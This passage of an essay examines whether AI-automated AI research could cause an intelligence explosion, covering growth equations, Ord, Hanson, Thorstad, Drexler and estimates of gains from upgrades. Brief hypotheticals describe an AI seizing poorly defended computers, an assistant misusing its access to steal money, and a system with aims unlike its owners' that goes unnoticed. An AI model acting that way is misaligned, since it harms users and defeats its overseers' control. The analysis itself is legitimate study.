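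A fast rise requires AI to automate more of the research than coding. If a project spends half its time writing code, a system that writes code instantly makes the project only twice as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI also has to choose the experiments and interpret the results, which is why Agent-4 matters so much in the AI 2027 scenario.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate that getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year, with wide margins of error, even without an increase in training compute. To illustrate how this could happen, suppose there are three stages between the two, each of which would take human researchers five years. If AI makes research 5 times faster in the first stage, 20 times in the second and 100 times in the third, the stages take twelve months, three months and eighteen days. Fifteen years of research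 then take less than sixteen months, with no stage skipped. The scenario's dates have since been revised, for instance in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but the mechanism doesn't depend on any particular year.

### The standard model

All of these accounts assume that AI improves its own research faster than the research gets harder. Economists have an equation for this kind of contest. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain technological progress. Applied to AI, it reads:

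dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a system can do the same work with half the compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. They call this the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

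The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call the fishing-out effect. If β were 0, a constant workforce could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β is 0.4, the same workforce's annual percentage gain falls to about 76% of its previous value each time efficiency doubles. In Bostrom's terms, β describes how recalcitrance rises, while L and λ together determine the effort.

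Jones's equation is rather pessimistic about human research. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows down, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially only because the population had too. Automated research is different because better technology supplies more researchers directly. If AI does all the work, and C is the compute on which it runs, then

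L = C × A

A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Putting C × A in place of L in the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute stays constant, A is the only variable on the right that changes. When λ is larger than β, the exponent λ−β is positive, so the growth rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time than the one before. When λ equals β, A grows exponentially. When λ is smaller than β, A still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

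Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When people do the research and their number keeps doubling at a steady pace, efficiency eventually doubles r times for each doubling of the workforce. If r is 1.5, two doublings of the workforce bring three doublings of efficiency. Once AI systems do the research, those three doublings of efficiency bring three more doublings of the workforce, and the process speeds up.

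From here on, r means the ratio λ/β, as Chan and colleagues use it. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.9.

### Two worked cases

Suppose AI takes over all the research at a company when algorithmic efficiency is doubling every six months, and that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce makes progress about 1.52 times as fast, but ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies that speed by about 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises to about 1.15 times its previous level, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long, or a little over five months.

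Now take λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The doubled workforce makes progress only about 1.32 times as fast, and the greater difficulty cuts it to 0.71. The growth rate falls slightly, and the next doubling takes about 1.07 times as long, or nearly six and a half months. After one doubling, the two cases are hardly more than a month apart, but they keep diverging:

| Total gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
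|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| about 1,000-fold | 35 months | 5 years | 7 years |
| about 1,000,000-fold | 43 months | 10 years | 21 years |

In the accelerating case, every five doublings take half as long as the five before. The first five take 23 months, the next five about 12, and the five after that about 6. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within 46 months, and the curve would have a mathematical singularity at that point. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite. The people who use such models expect them to hold for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish only until they run out of food.

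This model has a threshold, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor does, but a small upgrade that moved a system just past it would not cause a sudden jump. If λ exceeds β by only 0.01, each doubling takes 99.3% as long as the last. Starting from six months, the doubling time would take about 36 years to fall to three months. Fermi's reactor could run away with a neutron multiplication factor of only 1.0006 because each generation of neutrons follows the last so quickly, and nothing in AI research is nearly that fast.

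A wider margin has a much larger effect. Chan and colleagues use a first doubling time of four and a half months and an average of some early estimates, in which λ exceeds β by 0.39. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and research becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates rest on little data, and they come from a time when compute was also growing quickly.

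The worked cases leave out the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. If the effective workforce grew a thousandfold at that point, as the estimate of millions of researchers implies, research would immediately speed up by a factor of 1,000^λ, which is about 63 if λ is 0.6 and about 16 if λ is 0.4. In the second case r is below 1, so research would then slow down, but so gradually that efficiency could double some forty times before research returned to its old speed. Software would surely reach its limits long before that, so an r below 1 is less reassuring than it sounds. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore pay special attention to this initial speed-up and to how far software is from its limits.

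I would not rely on the exact factors of 63 and 16, because they come from applying the equation far beyond the evidence for it. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether λ stays the same when a workforce grows a thousandfold, and a million copies of one model may well have similar ideas. Companies will probably also automate the research gradually, which would spread the acceleration over several years.

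### More researchers or better ones

The model describes a rapidly growing supply of AI labour, which is different from rising intelligence, as in the hardware overhang example. Ord calls the process an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

Chan and colleagues also consider the case in which A measures training efficiency. A company then uses each improvement to train a more capable system with the same compute, so it gets better researchers instead of more of them. To use the same equation, they have to assume that these capability gains are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too generous or too cautious. If even a vast number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, for example, the model would underestimate the effect of the capability gains.

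Ord treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is reasonable for the speed of research, but it doesn't mean the process ends in superintelligence as defined here. Ord doubts that current architectures and training methods could make a system good at everything, even with unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. On tasks without such a check, performance may level off. AI research provides many quick checks, so a system could become extraordinarily good at improving software long before it was a good judge of a peace treaty.

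### Why improvement in rounds matters

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in efficiency instantly adds researchers who contribute to the next gain. In practice, improvements come in rounds. Researchers develop an idea, test it and train a new system, which can help with the next round only once it is running. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether unlimited growth in a finite time is possible.

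Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1, and its capability grows by its own square per round. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite at the end of the first round. If growth comes in discrete steps, capability is only 2 by then, and it reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three rounds. This growth is extremely fast, but capability always stays finite. As long as the rounds stay the same length, this is true however large each finite improvement is, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date.

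Growth can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the rounds have to get shorter and shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement, which has two parts:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, must come to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the rounds, added together, must exceed every limit.

The generation time must shrink fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first round lasts one year and each later round lasts half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. But if the rounds last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows past any number of years, even though the rounds' length approaches zero.

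The improvements don't have to grow for capability to become infinite by a finite date. They can even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit, but the rounds must shorten quickly enough. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the improvements are astronomically large, but the rounds shorten only in the slow pattern of a half, a third, a quarter and so on, and capability never becomes infinite. In the second, each improvement is smaller than the last, but the rounds shorten very slightly faster than in the first case, and capability does become infinite.

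Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, provided the classic example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He argued that when there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster. They take two years to double the speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) adds up to four years.

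Solomonoff's own calculation also assumed that people would spend a tenth of the cost of a full artificial research community on new machines each year. Under that assumption, his equations reached infinity after about eleven years. He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid, but he expected the artificial community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to computers and fusion bombs, arriving in a single year.

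Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. This is plausible for AI, since training a leading model from scratch can take that long or longer. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before. The fifth would have taken six weeks without this limit, but it now takes three months, as does every doubling after it. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the researchers think 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed grows 16-fold every year, compared with about 41% a year at the beginning.

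Developers might be able to reduce the minimum time each round of improvement takes. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI systems might keep shortening them. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Ord expects such savings to run out eventually, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. Some rounds are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, then use the new version to rewrite it again. But Ord thinks the gains from this would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. If he is right, the assistant with forty million users could not become superintelligent overnight just by rewriting its own tools.

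Even if each generation takes some minimum time, the doubling time can keep shrinking. If a larger workforce gets more done in each three-month round, one round may double efficiency, the next triple it and the one after that quadruple it. After two years, or eight rounds, efficiency has grown more than 360,000-fold, compared with 256-fold if every round had merely doubled it. This growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord argues that when improvement comes in rounds, such growth normally occurs without one.

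He thinks a likely course has several phases. AI research first grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the rounds of research get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before, and it finally levels off as the technology approaches some limit. Physics, the available chips or a flaw in the system that started the process might set that limit, so it could be far below perfect intelligence.

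Ord's correction rules out the vertical line on the graph, but the danger does not depend on that line. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord adds that faster research could mean larger jumps between successive released models. Suppose the assistant's developer makes its models more efficient on the schedule with the three-month floor and releases an update at the end of each year. The third year's update is twice as efficient as the second year's, the fourth year's is eight times as efficient as the third's, and each later update is sixteen times as efficient as the one before it.

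## The case that progress will stay gradual

Even if AI speeds up AI research, one upgraded system might not get far ahead of all others. Rivals could copy each improvement, further improvements could become too hard to find, or organisations could take years to make use of them. Not everyone who makes these arguments expects slow change. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks AI could one day make the world economy double every few months, but he doubts that a single project could grow that fast on its own.

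### Thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a debate that Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that tools often improve one another, but that the resulting bursts of progress usually end quickly. In human history, no more than three such bursts have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

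Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that letting the team see modern software would have changed the outcome, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

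Hanson thinks intelligence works the same way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes it as a collection of many tools, none fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. If he is right, no single discovery could make the assistant with forty million users better at accounting, chemistry and negotiation all at once, because its developers would have to improve each skill separately.

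Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a project's output feeds into its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's software helped his team write and share documents, but it didn't make them any smarter. An AI system that improves AI researchers would be increasing the intelligence that produces the ideas, which Engelbart could not do.

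The history of AI is mostly evidence against the idea that developers must supply each piece of knowledge separately. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that researchers repeatedly built human expertise into their programs, only to be outperformed by general methods that could use more computation. In chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs based on expert knowledge. Language models are a more striking case, since training one larger model can improve its performance in chemistry, translation and programming together.

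The models still depend on Hanson's small insights, which millions of people had and wrote down in the text the models learned from. A general method can evidently absorb existing knowledge very fast, but this doesn't show that it can produce new knowledge at the same speed. For example, nobody has written down how patients will react to a drug that no one has tried.

### Can rivals keep up?

One project might still find something important before the others. According to Hanson, its lead would be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices and if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead would be smaller if firms buy from one another, share technical standards and can see what their competitors are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed the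 more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but thought some of the conditions would be different for AI. Competitors share less when they are racing for one enormous prize than when they expect ordinary profits. Some advantages also can't be shared. For example, an AI system that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AI systems.

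If research speeds up, rivals also have to copy faster to keep the leader's advantage from growing. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, so the leader's are about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If research becomes ten times as fast, six months contain five years of progress at the recent pace, and the leader's algorithms are 243 times as efficient. Rivals with their own AI researchers might copy faster too, but they would have to cut their delay to less than three weeks to keep the original gap.

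In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, a rate that has stayed fairly steady because each innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. If past trends continue, he expects a transition within the next few centuries, probably to an economy dominated by AI. The transition would take roughly a decade, after which output would double every few months or faster.

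For one small venture to outgrow the rest of the world, several unusual things would have to happen together. It would have to discover a single extraordinarily powerful innovation and stop everyone else from using it while it grew. The resulting system would have to be good at managing its own enormous organisation, and it would have to be an agent with plans of its own, not just a tool. Hanson adds that a disaster also requires the system's aims to turn out very different from its owners', and nobody to notice in time despite careful testing. He accepts that this is logically possible but finds it very far from past experience. The three great changes in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) may each have started with one innovation, but large parts of the world then grew together.

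The list makes the scenario look less likely than it may be, because its conditions are not independent. A system that could redesign itself very quickly would probably also coordinate its copies better and be harder to catch. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what rule of inference lets Hanson extend the historical trend at all. The objection is fair because the trend consists of only three events, and none of them involved a machine that could design its successor.

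The leading AI projects are also no longer small. A project that pulled ahead would start with a large share of the world's computing power and might already have many millions of users. Hanson's historical evidence still suggests that a programmer in a basement won't take over the world, but it is weaker evidence against one of the largest companies gaining a dangerous lead.

### Harder ideas, and what the growth measures

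In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad questions whether self-improvement would make AI systems' intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours. He is willing to assume that AI systems may get close to human intelligence, but he considers accelerating growth from there an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, so its defenders have to do more than show that it is physically possible.

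A period of accelerating growth in AI would not show that the acceleration will last, because rapid growth often stops. A model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, because the growth rate had been rising along with the population. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion people by 2100.

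Thorstad expects a slowdown partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so they needed far more people and money to keep up the pace. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Having AI systems do the research doesn't remove this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

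Later models already account for this part of his case. The standard equation includes a term for ideas getting harder to find, and Thorstad acknowledges that some earlier models of explosive growth did too. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty. Chip capacity, for example, doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Research became much harder, yet each doubling of effort still yielded about five doublings of capacity. AI software may improve far less per doubling of effort, but falling research productivity alone can't show whether progress will stay gradual.

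Thorstad's second concern is bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as it is, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity are unlikely to become thousands of times faster overnight. Hardware is also approaching physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces too much heat.

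Models of a software explosion assume that the number of chips stays the same, so growth in them doesn't depend on building new factories. But the standard equation includes only researchers, so it leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for a free computer. Even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to tenfold, though, AI research would still move very fast.

Thorstad questions whether intelligence grows as fast as the resources used to produce it, and the models leave this part of his case most open. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration had grown exponentially, while performance in each field had improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become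 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind resources, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in resources.

This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points in their games, and a player rated 800 above can expect about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess programs' ratings rose only linearly, but the programs still went from losing to grandmasters to beating them almost every time.

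Even so, Thorstad is right that a millionfold gain in efficiency doesn't mean a millionfold gain in intelligence. The models of automated research include no measurement of how much intelligence a given gain in efficiency produces, so we can't use them to estimate how many times efficiency would have to double to get from a system that matches people to one that far exceeds them.

Thorstad also finds that the best-known philosophical arguments lack the evidence he asks for. Chalmers claims that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds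 that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed what he did.

Bostrom's argument uses the growth of computing. He imagines that a system's capability doubles every eighteen months while people put constant effort into improving it. Capability then grows in proportion to its current level, so recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further gain) must fall in inverse proportion to capability. Once the system does the work itself, effort also rises in proportion to capability. The rate of improvement is then proportional to capability squared, and the equation gives infinite capability in a finite time.

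Thorstad objects to both assumptions. The effort that went into chips rose eighteen-fold instead of staying constant, and doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double a computer's intelligence. These objections seem decisive against Bostrom's use of the history of chips, but they don't refute the later models, which already allow for ideas getting harder to find.

The strength of Thorstad's argument depends on how far superintelligence is beyond present capabilities. He concedes that declining research productivity may not seriously hinder modest advances beyond present knowledge. It becomes a serious obstacle when small losses accumulate over many rounds of improvement. Building a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice may take a great many rounds. But a machine that beat the best people at nearly every intellectual task, as reliably as chess programs beat grandmasters,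 would also be a superintelligence, and building it might take far fewer.

### Automated research without a self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could drive very fast progress in AI without the self-improving machine that most accounts of an intelligence explosion describe. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a model's structure, choosing its training settings and building tests for it. If AI can learn to do any human task, it can learn to do these, and each task it takes over makes the remaining work faster. The technology as a whole then improves itself without any single system having to change its own code.

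Drexler imagines a growing range of systems that each do a limited job, rather than one general agent. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. Some of the systems develop new services, and together they can eventually do anything a general agent could. The process may produce an agent that plans and acts, but it doesn't need one to continue.

Drexler's argument relies on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he can already solve hard problems. In humans the two normally go together, but AI developers already separate them when they release models that no longer learn. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler uses translation as his example. A superhuman translator might know more about chemistry, history and human motives than anyone alive, but it would still only turn text in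 one language into text in another.

Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares AI development with the way people have built machines that outperform their own bodies. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Engineers may likewise have no reason to build one AI system that both runs election campaigns and designs rockets.

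Drexler accepts that somebody could still build a dangerous self-improving agent, but he argues that by then the world would already have superhuman services for security, planning and research. Other AI systems could watch for such an agent and help people contain it. Progress could still be fast. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace of automated AI research, and he warns that even extreme risks could arise sooner than people expect.

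Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) quotes several critics of this view. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would come first, because they need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained to do a whole job had outperformed systems assembled from separately designed parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that insisting on parts that communicate in ways people can understand would be uncompetitive.

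Alexander had three doubts of his own. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, so a system may need common sense gained in many other fields. Drexler answered that such a system could still be a service, but Alexander wasn't sure. Second, agents might be easier to train than services, for example if systems learned by practising in simulated worlds. Third, good thinking may require a system to choose what to read or which part of a problem to work on first, which is a little like being an agent.

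Hanson defended Drexler by comparing AI systems with companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars now think firms stay smaller unless there is a particular reason to be large. A firm does a job itself when the work needs close coordination with its other activities, and otherwise it often does better to buy from a specialist. For similar reasons, Hanson expects very capable AI systems to have a lot of internal structure.

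Drexler's description of research fits the AI of 2026 well. Developers have automated their work one task at a time, and they improve a model by training it centrally and then releasing a new version. His expectation of specialised products has held up less well, and Shah was closer to the truth on this point. Drexler thought that translation, theorem proving and military strategy would probably run on substantially different systems. In the 2018 talk, he doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, and asked what single reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of a tennis-playing robot. Predicting the next word in a text turned out to cover the first two, and a single model can now answer chemistry questions, translate Greek, write software and use tools to carry out a plan.

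If each task had its own AI service, improving the translation service would not change the payment service. But the assistant with forty million users relies on one model for mail, code and payments, so a single upgrade changes how it does all three.

The general agents of 2026 operate alongside other capable AI systems, as Drexler hoped. But a bank's fraud detector may run on an older version of the model that powers the assistant. It would then be weaker than the new version and might share some of its blind spots. The protection Drexler describes works only if defenders have systems of comparable ability at about the same time, and the faster models improve, the sooner defenders need the new ones.

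### Fast capability, slow organisations

Upgrading a model can take a day, but a hospital may need years to change how it treats patients. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI capabilities. They still expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, and they are taking the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to start a research organisation that will study it.

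Kapoor and colleagues think that AI will be transformative and that the obstacles to its use are real, but that people can remove some of them. Their view falls between two others. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles and compress a century of progress into a few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

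Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, an AI system that found it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. A smarter system would save no more time unless it also helped with the testing. They would then ask which parts of the trials computer simulation could replace, and how regulators might have to change.

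Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap in capability between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has improved very quickly, and open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If that weakness lasts, people will still have to do part of the research, and the feedback loop will be slower. The result applies only to the agents they tested, however, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Their argument about organisations would still hold if a later model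 passed.

That argument is strongest for a technology that people have yet to adopt. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to replace its machines and often rearrange its layout. The assistant's users have already made the equivalent change by giving it access to their affairs, so no one has to adopt anything when its developer installs a better model.

Turning the model's new abilities into benefits would still take time, because people would have to reorganise their work and new drugs would have to go through trials. Harm can require much less cooperation. An assistant that misused its access to steal money or damage software would not have to wait for its victims to change how they worked. The slowness of organisations therefore protects more against sudden economic upheaval than against a dangerous system they already use. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more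 resilient to such harms, but that would also take time, because it is a large organisational change.

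## How large the jumps from single upgrades have been so far

In their debate about sudden jumps, Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly used examples other than language models, such as Bitcoin and the first nuclear reactor. Developers have since added tools, new training methods and longer reasoning to existing models, and researchers have estimated how much these upgrades helped.

It is hard to tell whether ten more points on a mathematics test is a bigger improvement than ten more on a chemistry test, so researchers convert both into training compute. An upgrade's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to provide the same benefit without the upgrade. For example, if a model scores 70% with the upgrade and would need five times the training compute to score 70% without it, the gain is 5.

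To turn a gain into years, we need to know how fast effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) normally grows:

years of progress = log(gain) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gain equals one year of ordinary progress, a hundredfold gain equals two years, and a threefold gain equals about six months. Tenfold is a reasonable round number, since Genewein and colleagues report fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, which multiply to twelvefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of efficiency growth, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about sixtyfold a year for reaching a level of capability that an earlier model has already reached. Combined with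 fourfold growth in compute, that would make a tenfold gain equal to only about five months of progress.

Ordinary progress also consists largely of upgrades, so a gain of 10 puts a system ahead of the trend only if it takes the developer less than a year.

### Upgrades added after training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much language models had gained from techniques applied after the main training run. They ran no experiments of their own. In most cases, they found published results in which a small model with one of these techniques beat a larger model without it, then calculated how much more compute the larger model had needed. This usually gives a lower bound on the gain.

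Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. This extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used for the model's original training. Toolformer then did better on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

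The table gives a selection of their estimates, with the last column added on the assumption that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Upgrade | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | many tests | over 9 | none | 10 times | about 1 |
| Software that lets the model plan, test and retry | programming | over 10 | none | 80 times | over 1 |
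| Using tools such as a calculator | facts, arithmetic, dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged | over 1.3 |
| Training on programming puzzles the model wrote itself | programming | over 22 | 0.04% | unchanged | over 1.3 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | over 1.4 |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | mathematics | over 67 | 10% | unchanged | over 1.8 |
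| Training to follow instructions | following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.3% | unchanged | over 3.6 |

These upgrades were cheap to add, although some made every answer much more expensive. Most also improved only a few skills. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with writing a letter, whereas a larger training run tends to improve both. Even the training that produced a gain of over 3,900 had no effect on many other language tests. That figure is probably so high because merely enlarging a model does little to make it follow instructions, so it doesn't mean the upgrade was equivalent to almost four years of general progress.

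The highest estimates also depend heavily on how researchers extrapolate from the data. For the model trained on scientific text, a direct comparison with a larger model gives a gain of over 67 on a hard mathematics test. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is 1,700. It rises to 1.2 million if the model also answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high.

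Training on self-written puzzles comes closest to a system improving itself. The model wrote puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones before writing more. This worked well compared with a model that had no special training in programming, but Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain over a stronger starting model.

It is unclear how far the gains from separate upgrades add up. AlphaCode's developers applied six techniques, one after another, to a programming model that solved 6.7% of its test problems. The final model solved 12.2%, a total gain of 5.5 percentage points, although three of the six techniques lowered the score. In mathematics, a better way of training the second model that picks the answers added about 8 points to what the earlier method had achieved.

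### Sudden abilities and the choice of test

Davidson and colleagues also observe that many upgrades work only in large enough models. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps large models more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly distinguishes training methods that help at every size from those that help only with a lot of compute in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A developer who tried a method of the second kind on a small model could dismiss it, then be surprised by its effect on a large one.

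In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose steeply. If abilities develop this way, a developer can't predict what the next model will do by looking at smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from how models were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the full answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. As the model steadily gets better at single digits, its score stays near zero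 for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead scored GPT-3 models by how far their answers were from the correct ones, their arithmetic improved much more smoothly.

Their explanation accounts for many of the steep curves, but some real tasks are also all-or-nothing. If the assistant with forty million users gets one digit of an account number wrong, the payment fails. For its users, the payment feature would be useless for years and then suddenly become reliable. The developer could have predicted this by measuring accuracy per digit, but only if it knew beforehand to track that measure. Nobody has an equally obvious list of parts to check for a skill such as running a company or breaking into a bank.

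### Training models to reason

The most important upgrade of the past few years was training models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first such reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 20% more training compute, so it is a good test of how much a new method can improve an existing model.

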